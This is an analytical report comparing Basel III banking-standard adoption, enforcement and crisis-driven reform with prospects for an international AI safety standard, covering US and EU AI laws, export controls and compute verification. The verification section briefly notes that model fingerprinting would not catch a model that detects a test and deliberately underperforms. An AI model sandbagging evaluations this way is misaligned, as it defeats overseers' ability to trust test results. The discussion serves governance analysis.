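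The other serious departure was in the internal ratings-based approach, where the EU softened the treatment of loans to companies and governments. For example, EU law multiplies the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized companies by 0.7619. On a loan of 1 million euros with a risk weight of 100%, this cuts the requirement from 80,000 euros to about 61,000. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* traces both departures to the EU's legislative process, which changed the rules to favour bank lending to governments and companies. Both weak American components stem instead from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which bars banking regulators from relying on credit rating agencies' ratings, as the Basel text does.

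These grades cover only the wording of the rules, not how strictly a country supervises its banks or whether the banks have enough capital. A country also gets no credit for being stricter than Basel elsewhere. Many members have amended their rules after a review, but the EU kept the derivatives exemption and later extended the small-company discount to larger loans. In October 2025 the Committee renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant", according to a note in its full report on the United States, *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014). It gave clarity as the reason, though the new name also sounds milder.

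The reviews are slow. The Basel Committee began a new round in 2025, covering the leverage ratio and the revised risk weights. It expects to publish its reports on the United States and the EU in 2027 and 2029, although the revised rules were supposed to start in January 2023.

### Three American versions of one agreement

American regulators published their first proposal for adopting the final Basel III rules in July 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023), the proposal would have applied to banks with at least $100 billion in assets and raised their requirements for common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, by 16% overall. Banks would have had from July 2025 to July 2028 to adjust.

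This version went beyond Basel in places, such as by setting higher risk weights for mortgages so that the largest banks would not gain an advantage over smaller American ones. After banks campaigned against it, Michael Barr announced a retreat in September 2024. *The Next Steps on Capital* (Barr 2024) set out a new plan that would have raised requirements for the very largest banks by 9%, lowered the mortgage weights to the Basel level, and spared banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets from nearly all the changes. Part of the retreat therefore brought the American rules closer to the international standard.

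Barr's plan never became a formal proposal. Michelle Bowman replaced him as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, and in March 2026 the regulators published a third version. Barr, who was still on the Federal Reserve's board, voted against it. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures that make the rules weaker than Basel III, and warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries copy them.

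His best example is trading. Suppose the standardised approach requires 100 million francs of capital for a bank's trading positions and the bank's own model requires 60 million. If the Basel output floor applied to these positions alone, the bank would need at least 72.5 million. Under the American proposal, which has no floor, it would need 60 million. If the bank's model gave 130 million, the bank would need 130 million under Basel but only 100 million in the United States, where the standardised figure would serve as a cap.

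Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the deviations "modest". She said that some follow from the ban on using credit ratings, and that the most significant one makes American rules stricter because banks could no longer use internal models for loans. She added that she would question whether the United States should take part in the Committee if it demanded "blind adherence".

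Barr and Bowman were partly measuring different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that the Basel part of the package alone would raise requirements for the largest banks by 1.6%, and that other recent rules would more than cancel the increase. Barr estimates that the combined changes would cut requirements for the most systemically important banks by 6%, or $60 billion. About half of that cut comes from a smaller surcharge on these banks. The American surcharge was already stricter than the Basel one, so reducing it does not necessarily break the agreement, but dropping the output floor for trading clearly departs from it.

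The March proposal did not say when the rules would start (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). According to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), the Federal Reserve has scheduled a vote on the final version for 10 December 2026.

### Waiting for the United States

Britain had nearly finished its own rules when the American ones stalled. It had already moved the start date twice, most recently to January 2026. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, moved it again to January 2027, saying this would allow time for American plans to become clearer. It also mentioned "competitiveness and growth considerations" in its full statement, quoted in Global Trade Review's *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*. By July it was consulting on further changes to the trading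 rules (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025).

The EU applied most of Basel III from 1 January 2025 but twice postponed the trading rules by a year. The European Commission (2025) said it wanted a level playing field for European banks while other countries delayed. In June 2026 it adopted a third measure, which starts the rules in January 2027 with three years of temporary adjustments. AFME (2026), a trade association for European financial markets, welcomed a multiplier that "offsets any rise in capital requirements for market risk" until the end of 2029. Unless Parliament or the member states object, the trading rules will not raise any European bank's capital requirement until seven years after the date agreed in Basel.

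European regulators may have used the American delay partly as an excuse, since their own banks wanted more time too. But the pattern of adoption suggests that competition mattered. By the end of September 2025, the revised rules for loans and the output floor were in force in around 80% of the 27 jurisdictions the Committee tracks, and the trading rules in nearly 40%. European banks compete directly with American ones in trading, and much less in lending to households and small companies. The trading rules are also the most complicated part of the package, which probably explains some of the gap.

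More recently, the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards by March or would do so shortly. Such counts give every country equal weight, but the United States, which was not in that 75%, is home to eight of the 29 banks on the FSB's list of the most systemically important.

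An international AI standard would probably face a similar delay. Governments would adopt duties to publish documents and report incidents fairly quickly, but postpone those that hold back a product's release, because they affect competition most. This forecast depends on at least one country with leading developers staying outside the standard or adopting it late. If the United States and China both started on time, other governments would lose their best argument for waiting.

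### The crypto-asset standard

In December 2022 the Committee agreed on a standard for banks that hold crypto-assets. It gave bitcoin and similar assets a risk weight of 1,250%. Since 8% of 1,250% is 100%, a bank would need a franc of capital for every franc of bitcoin it held. Stablecoins are crypto-assets designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The standard gave many of them the same weight as bitcoin because they run on networks that anyone can join.

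The United States refused to adopt this standard, and Britain did not adopt it either. American policy had become much friendlier to crypto-assets, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law to support dollar stablecoins. In November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of the standard, citing recent market developments. Its oversight body endorsed the review in March 2026. The Committee promised a progress report later in the year, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee discusses recent market developments* (2026).

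The review had reasonable technical grounds, because stablecoins had grown quickly and the 2022 text treated many of them very severely. But it also shows that a new government can withdraw its country's consent to a standard. Two other members had adopted the crypto-asset rules in the year before the review, and may now have to rewrite them. Countries with little influence over an AI standard would run the same risk by adopting it early. They might reasonably wait until the United States had put it into law, which would slow adoption further.

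### Silicon Valley Bank and the size cut-offs

A liquidity rule in Basel III requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Each country decides whether the rule also covers its smaller banks. In 2019, after Congress loosened the law, American regulators exempted most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, but not those that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets.

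Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets and was therefore exempt. It had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. American rules also let a bank of its size leave those losses out of its capital ratio until it sold the bonds. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. In its 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve estimated that in February the bank held about 17% less in liquid assets than the pre-2019 rules would have required.

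The liquidity rule might not have saved the bank, since no 30-day test assumes that a quarter of deposits will leave in a day. But it would have shown supervisors the shortage earlier, and they could have acted on it. The exemption was consistent with the international agreement, so the Committee could have given a perfect grade without detecting the problem.

Regulators have since closed part of the gap. Barr's 2024 plan kept the requirement to count losses on bonds, and the 2026 proposal extends it to banks of this size. But regulators may also raise the cut-offs. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that banks hoped the cut-offs would rise with the economy, and according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its fixed-dollar cut-offs every five years.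 If the economy grew by 5% a year in cash terms, a $100 billion cut-off that rose with it would reach about $128 billion after five years.

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, faster than its supervisors adapted. California's AI law places heavier duties on companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so its requirements could also lag behind a company's growth. A start-up that released a dangerous model in March and earned a billion dollars by December would not face those duties until the following January.

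### Rules that exist on paper

Most countries outside the Committee have adopted at least some of its standards, but they do not always apply them. In *Governing Finance*, Andrew Walter (2008) studied Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, which foreign governments and lenders pressed to adopt Western financial standards after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. He found that governments often passed the rules but did not apply them strictly, which he called "mock compliance". This was most common where the rules would have been costly for powerful local companies and where outsiders could not easily see how officials applied them.

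Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz (2017) found in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* that many developing countries had adopted parts of Basel II or III, although the Committee had designed these standards for much more complex banking systems and local supervisors had few staff to apply them. Later research led by Jones examined Angola, where the central bank adopted international standards partly to reassure the foreign banks that handled the country's dollar payments, while politically connected local banks escaped strict enforcement.

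Mock compliance is a likely outcome for AI if access to models or chips depends on passing a law. Sam Altman's proposed forum would offer technology to countries that follow its rules. A government could copy another country's AI act in a few months, but testing frontier models takes specialists whom even rich governments struggle to hire. The banking cases suggest that countries would pass the law and leave it largely unused if outsiders checked only the text. The risk would be small in a country with no frontier developer of its own, but greater if that country hosted large data centres that foreign developers used for training.

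### AI laws in Europe and the United States

The code of practice for the EU AI Act is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
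| Main duties | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model, send reports to the European Commission | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent checks | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | None required | None required |
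| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

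The largest difference is in the fines. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. Differences in deadlines matter less, because a developer can meet the shortest one everywhere at little cost. For a bank, meeting the strictest capital requirements worldwide would be expensive.

Differences in definitions are harder to manage. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer may not have to report it. A table of deadlines would show only that California allows more time, even though it has no deadline for this incident. A team applying the Basel Committee's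 method to SB 53, with the EU code as the standard, would probably approve its rules on safety frameworks and give lower ratings to its rules on outside evaluation and incident reporting.

State laws have also converged somewhat. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, and presented the two laws as a common benchmark. New York placed its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. The states converged by copying one another, without an international body. Their task was easier than the Basel Committee's because they were regulating the same American companies and no state had a rival industry to protect.

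### Delays and federal pre-emption

Governments have already begun to delay parts of their AI laws, as they did with the Basel rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal did not change the dates for the most powerful models. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

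In the United States, the greater threat to the state laws is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed a law that does. New York opened registration for large developers in November 2026 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

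A US federal law could help or hurt an international agreement. If it set binding duties, other governments would have one American rule to negotiate over instead of several. If it replaced the state laws with only voluntary commitments, Europe would face much the same choice it faced over the trading rules. European developers would have a good case for delay, and the Commission has accepted that argument from banks three times.

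### Do developers move or withhold their models?

There is little evidence that AI safety laws have caused developers to move work abroad. The leading American companies have kept their headquarters in California since SB 53 took effect. Moving would not help them much, because the EU and US states regulate companies that sell in their markets, wherever they train their models. To avoid these laws, a developer would also have to give up its customers in those markets.

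The clearest examples of companies withholding products involve laws other than AI safety rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' posts as training data, a privacy law issue. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU that year, blaming a competition law, then released most of them there in April 2025. These cases show that a large company will hold back a product to avoid legal risk or to put pressure on a regulator, but not which motive mattered more or how developers would respond to a safety rule.

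American export controls provide better evidence that AI developers move work abroad to avoid restrictions. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, Chinese developers rented the same chips in data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely.

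Developers can therefore move training across borders when avoiding a national rule is worthwhile. They had much more to gain from avoiding the chip controls than they do from avoiding current safety laws. If one country required months of outside testing before a company could train a large model or use it internally, developers would have a strong reason to do that work elsewhere. Governments could reduce this incentive by applying the rule to any company that sells in their market, including to the models it uses internally abroad.

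## What makes countries and companies comply with a standard that has no legal force?

Most members of the Basel Committee eventually adopt most of its rules, even though it can't fine a bank or a government. Members accept the rules more easily because they helped write them, and they also know that other governments, lenders and investors can make it costly to ignore the rules. Some of these pressures are much stronger than others. An AI standard would start with weak versions of most of them, but control over the supply of chips and models would add a pressure that banking never had.

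### Grades, assessments and markets

The mildest pressure is embarrassment. Officials have to keep meeting the colleagues who graded their country's rules, and critics at home can quote a bad grade. This pressure works best on gaps that nobody at home wants to defend. The EU kept its derivatives exemption despite it, and that exemption benefited European governments and companies.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also assess countries' financial systems, partly against principles for bank supervision that the Basel Committee wrote. When a government needs a loan, the IMF can make reform a condition, as it did in Indonesia and South Korea after the crisis of 1997. That is usually enough to get a law passed, though Walter's work on mock compliance suggests it does less to get the law applied. Rich countries rarely borrow from the IMF, so they can delay their assessments.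 The United States did not complete its first until 2010. The assessors can also be wrong. In 2006 they called the outlook for Ireland's financial system positive, and two years later the Irish government had to guarantee its banks' debts.

Investors can punish a weak bank by charging it more to borrow, and rating agencies help them decide which banks are weak. In the late 1990s, international lenders charged Japanese banks a "Japan premium" that came close to a percentage point at its worst, or almost $100 million a year on $10 billion of borrowing. Most of these banks reported capital ratios above the Basel minimum, but the lenders doubted the figures and the supervisors behind them. This pressure can be severe, but it tends to come late, and it weakens when investors expect a government rescue.

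### BCCI and the American law of 1991

A country can also refuse to let in banks from places with poor supervision. The United States began requiring this by law after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated in about 70 countries until regulators closed it for fraud in July 1991. *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report on the affair, quotes William Taylor, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, on the gaps in BCCI's supervision. BCCI ran most of its business from London. Its holding company and one of its main subsidiaries were chartered in Luxembourg but did no banking there, so Luxembourg did not supervise the group as a whole. Nobody else did either. BCCI had also secretly bought control of American banks through front men.

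Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act that December. *The Foreign Bank Supervision Act of 1991*, by Gail, Norton and O'Neal, describes it as part of the response to BCCI and to an Italian state bank's questionable activities in the United States. Under the Act, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a branch. The Federal Reserve must find that authorities in the bank's home country supervise its worldwide business comprehensively. It can also close an existing branch if home supervision is inadequate, and in urgent cases it can do so without a hearing. The bank can appeal a closure to a court.

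Congress loosened the test in 1996 by allowing the Federal Reserve to admit a bank whose home authorities are still "actively working" towards full supervision. It tightened the test in 2010. If a foreign bank could threaten American financial stability, the Federal Reserve may now also consider whether the bank's home country is building suitable regulation to reduce that risk.

The law puts pressure on foreign governments through their own banks, because a bank that wants a New York branch has a reason to ask for better supervision at home. Early results suggest that the law worked more by delay than by refusal. GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, counted 96 applications by January 1996. The Federal Reserve had approved 45 and was still reviewing 28. Applicants had withdrawn 17, in some cases partly because of questions about supervision, and the Federal Reserve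 had returned six, mostly for lack of information. It had formally rejected none, but applications took more than a year on average.

Expulsion was even rarer. Federal regulators took 40 formal enforcement actions against foreign banks between 1993 and 1995, but the Federal Reserve ordered only one bank, Daiwa, to leave the United States. Daiwa's New York office had hidden $1.1 billion in trading losses, and Japan's finance ministry had known about them for about six weeks before American regulators did.

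In 1992 the Basel Committee made supervision of a bank's whole group an international minimum standard and accepted that host countries could restrict banks that were not supervised this way. As with the capital accord, a large financial centre acted first and the Committee followed. Refusing entry is probably the strongest pressure one country can put on another's bank rules, but it works only if foreign banks need access to the market, so a small country's refusal would have little effect. The American test is also narrower than the Basel standards, since a country could pass it by supervising its banks thoroughly even if its capital rules departed from Basel.

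Once a country has adopted the rules, its own supervisors do most of the enforcing. The largest American banks have examiners who work on the premises, read confidential files and can demand changes that the public never hears about. Supervisors can also impose severe penalties. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing because its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and the limit stayed in place for seven years. But examiners don't always act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Supervisors can also enforce only the rules their own country has adopted, even if those fall far short of the Basel standards.

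### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no more legal power than the Basel Committee, but its verdicts have measurable costs. The G7 created it to set standards against money laundering, and its remit later grew to include the financing of terrorism. A team of about five experts visits a country for around ten working days, and FATF members discuss the team's report at least 27 weeks later. Three times a year, the FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those that are not cooperating.

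Grey-listing does not itself restrict any transaction, but many banks build official country lists into their compliance software (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). When the FATF adds a country, the software sends more of that country's payments for manual checks, and some banks cut ties with banks there altogether. They do this without the FATF having to ask, because they want to protect themselves from their own regulators.

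Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimate that bank and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Inflows recover by only 40% to 70% when a country comes off the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Emerging and developing economies bear most of the losses.

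Other estimates vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose from its inclusion* repeated that figure when Kenya joined the list. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. The estimates differ partly because listed countries already have weak institutions, which deter investors anyway, and because banks may pull back before the announcement. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, the fall in bank inflows is not statistically significant until they control for conditions such as American interest rates. Listing probably does reduce inflows, but by an uncertain amount. Some of the money may also move to informal channels that the data miss, and Lagarda and Verastegui do not test whether listing reduces money laundering.

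A Basel grade has no such effect, because banks' software doesn't respond to it. The FATF's system depends on a simple public list, intermediaries who fear penalties for ignoring it, and a known set of reforms that will get a country removed. It is also much harder on weak countries than on strong ones. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest mark for transparency about who owns companies, but never put it on the grey list.

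### Which of these pressures exist for AI?

No international body yet grades countries' AI rules or makes loans conditional on them. Publicity does have some effect on companies. For example, METR's reviews put Anthropic under pressure to explain its own estimates, though they would have been more effective if outsiders could have seen the evidence.

Investors have so far given AI developers little reason to be careful, since shareholders gain from a faster release and would bear little of the harm from an accident. Securities law may help more, because a company that misleads investors in a filing can face lawsuits and penalties. A developer that sells shares to the public therefore has a stronger reason to be accurate in such a filing than in a voluntary safety report. Anthropic, for example, announced in a filing for investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

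The EU's AI Act has the nearest equivalent to refusing entry. It allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the European market. But the Commission assesses the model and its developer, not the supervision in the developer's home country. A rule closer to the 1991 law would admit a developer only if authorities in its home country supervised the whole company, including models it never releases. The United States has no such supervisor today, so American developers would be refused unless the EU copied the 1996 exception for countries making progress toward such supervision.

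Frontier AI also has no full counterpart to bank supervisors who work on the premises, though Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators similar access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits with graded levels of assurance, so that readers would know how deeply the auditors had looked. It also considers alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

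An AI version of the grey list would need companies to do what banks do for the FATF. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and insurers could apply extra checks to a listed developer, or to data centres in a listed country. They would have little reason to do so unless their own governments penalised them for careless dealings. Export controls already penalise chip suppliers in this way, though for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

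### Access to models and chips

Altman's proposed forum would reward those who follow the rules with access to the technology. In May 2026 OpenAI had also backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The two ideas are hard to combine because Washington restricts the American technology that China most wants.

In January 2025, the Biden administration designed a similar scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some models. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give buyers access to the most advanced models and large clusters of chips if they were willing to accept certain safety and security measures. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would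 not enforce the rule, and it formally removed most of it in November 2026. Allies had objected to Washington sorting them into tiers, and they would probably object again if the tiers were based on safety.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how fast such leverage can work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to block every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company says it disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

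The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about ways around the models' safeguards, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find, and said the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. There was no published standard that could have settled the disagreement.

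On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

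The government thus obtained safety commitments from a leading developer in less than three weeks, far faster than any Basel process. But it negotiated them privately with one company, and other developers can't tell from the outcome what they must do to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law.

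By contrast, the November 2026 rule on remote access requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many chips could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year, about the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't escape the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

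The licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it trains or how carefully. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get round existing chip restrictions. A Chinese developer can't escape the requirement by testing its models more thoroughly, so the rule gives it no reason to do so. To enforce a safety standard, the United States would have to offer licences in return for compliance and keep its word. Its record so far would not reassure a buyer. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of H200 chips to China.

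The United States will probably use this leverage for safety only where it already sees a threat to national security, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks. It is unlikely to cut off a country's chips over late incident reports from a developer there. The 1991 banking law supports this forecast. Congress made access to the American market depend on how foreign banks were supervised at home only after a foreign bank had harmed Americans, and when American banks were already supervised. The forecast holds only while the United States has no binding federal safety law. If Congress passed one, export licences would be an obvious tool for holding foreign developers to the same duties.

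Even then, the tool would miss some developers. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for anyone to download. Chips already in a developer's data centre keep working after a government refuses the next shipment, although the developer will fall behind as they age.

### If the United States breaks the rules

The country with the most leverage may also be the one that breaks the agreement. When American regulators proposed rules weaker than Basel III in March 2026, no other country threatened to close American banks' branches. Shutting out the largest American banks would have hurt European companies that borrow from them, and the US government could have retaliated.

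An AI standard would have the same weakness. If an American developer broke it with its government's approval, the United States would be unlikely to withhold chips from its own company. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the June order proof of a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI. If Washington uses its control more often, other countries will spend more to escape it.

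Other countries have some leverage. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. But these governments depend on the United States for defence, trade or both, so they would probably use this leverage only after a very serious breach.

One partial remedy is to prevent any single country from deciding on enforcement alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that technology for checking compliance can also be used to enforce it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The United States would give up a great deal by accepting this. It might accept in return for the power to check China's compliance, but is less likely to do so for allies, who can offer it less.

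### What an inspector would have to check

An AI inspector would not have the audited accounts that a bank examiner starts with. The inspector would have to establish both that the developer used its declared computing power as it claims and that it has no undeclared computing power elsewhere. Baker and colleagues distinguish these two tasks and consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

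An inspector could check a developer's claims about training compute by repeating part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. The inspector would pick an interval at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy, and see whether the result closely matched the later copy. Repeating a few short intervals would cost much less than repeating the whole run. The inspector would have to use computers that both sides trusted, since the check would involve the developer's most valuable secrets. Researchers also need better ways to detect data and code designed to fool the check.

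To verify test results, an inspector would need to know that the tested model is the one in use. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file, would reveal any later change to the file. The inspector could then repeat the tests on a file with the same fingerprint. These checks would catch a developer that tested a less dangerous version of its model, but not a model that detects the test and performs below its ability.

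Models used only inside the company are the hardest to check, because no customer sees them. The inspector would have to account for all the computing done in the data centre. Suppose it contains 10,000 H200 chips, which at 40% of their top speed perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. Each month the developer declares 7 × 10^24 operations for serving customers and 2 × 10^24 for training, which leaves 10^24 unexplained. After ten months the unexplained operations would add up to 10^25, enough to train a model above the European threshold. But if the chips had averaged 35% of their top speed, they would have performed only about 9 × 10^24 operations a month, which matches the declaration. The inspector therefore needs a good independent estimate of how heavily the chips were used, and Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

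Engineers are working on ways to check what AI chips are being used for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used recordings of the electric current drawn by an H200 chip during training, everyday use and non-AI work, including training hidden inside a workload declared as customer service. The experiment is a useful start, but a data centre has thousands of chips, and its operator would have time to practise deceiving the test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the data passing in and out of a cluster for later checks. The device is still a schematic design, and it would not help to find a data centre that nobody had declared.

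*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares many such methods and finds that those best suited to verifying a treaty mostly need more research, while those ready now would be of limited use for that purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because they think physical inspection can often make up for missing technology. That is plausible for counting chips in a known building. Inspection would be less useful for telling what the chips are computing, unless the inspectors could also see the developer's records.

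The methods closest to being ready rely on people. Governments could protect and reward employees who report violations, interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres. A large secret project needs many employees, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness of these methods is uncertain, because it depends largely on how loyal the staff are and how few of them need to know. In a country that punishes informers harshly, inspectors would need other evidence.

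Current law gives inspectors much less than this. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, but its powers mainly cover models offered in Europe. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it has no inspectors to check them. Under the federal framework that President Trump set up in June 2026, the government asks developers for access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, but developers can decline. No country has yet given another country's inspectors the right to enter its developers' data centres.

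## Are the rules rewritten only after a crisis?

Governments have usually accepted intrusive new banking rules only after a serious failure, and most large changes to the Basel rules followed a failed bank or a financial crisis. But there are exceptions, and an agreement reached after a crisis does not always close the gap in the rules that caused it.

### From Herstatt to Credit Suisse

The years in this table run from the month each bank failed or, for the financial crisis, from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

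| Trigger | Gap it exposed | Reform | Years to agreement | Years to full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herstatt, June 1974 | No agreement on who supervised a bank's foreign offices | Concordat, December 1975 | 1.5 | No deadline |
| Banco Ambrosiano, summer 1982 | Nobody supervised its Luxembourg holding company | Revised Concordat, May 1983 | Under 1 | About 10 |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Too little capital for trading and complex securities | Basel 2.5, July 2009 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
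| Financial crisis | Too little shareholders' money and too little cash | First part of Basel III, December 2010 | 2.2 | 10.3 |
| Financial crisis | Banks' models gave similar assets very different weights | Last part of Basel III, December 2017 | 9.2 | 19.3, if the timetable holds |
| Credit Suisse, March 2023 | Very fast withdrawals, and a parent bank with thin capital | Reviews, but no new Basel standard in the first two years | None yet | None yet |

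The Group of Ten governors adopted the Concordat in December 1975, according to *バーゼル銀行監督委員会を通じた銀行監督における国際協力の発展* (Watanabe, 2009). It divided the supervision of foreign branches and subsidiaries between a bank's home and host countries. But it did not address the problem that had halted New York's interbank market, which was that Herstatt had received German marks for trades on which it still owed dollars. Banks had no common system for settling both sides of a currency trade at the same time until 2002.

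Banco Ambrosiano, a Milan bank, failed with large debts at a holding company in Luxembourg. Italy protected the Milan bank's depositors but not the holding company's creditors, and Luxembourg did not regard the company as a bank. The Basel Committee revised the Concordat within a year, but BCCI kept exploiting much the same gap until 1991. The Committee turned the revised Concordat's principle into a minimum standard only in 1992.

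After 2008 the Committee made some changes quickly and others slowly. Esho and colleagues call the July 2009 package, known as Basel 2.5, "quick fixes" for clear faults in Basel II. Basel III took much longer because members had to agree on how much more capital banks needed. They also gave banks years to build up that capital so that they would not cut lending during a recession.

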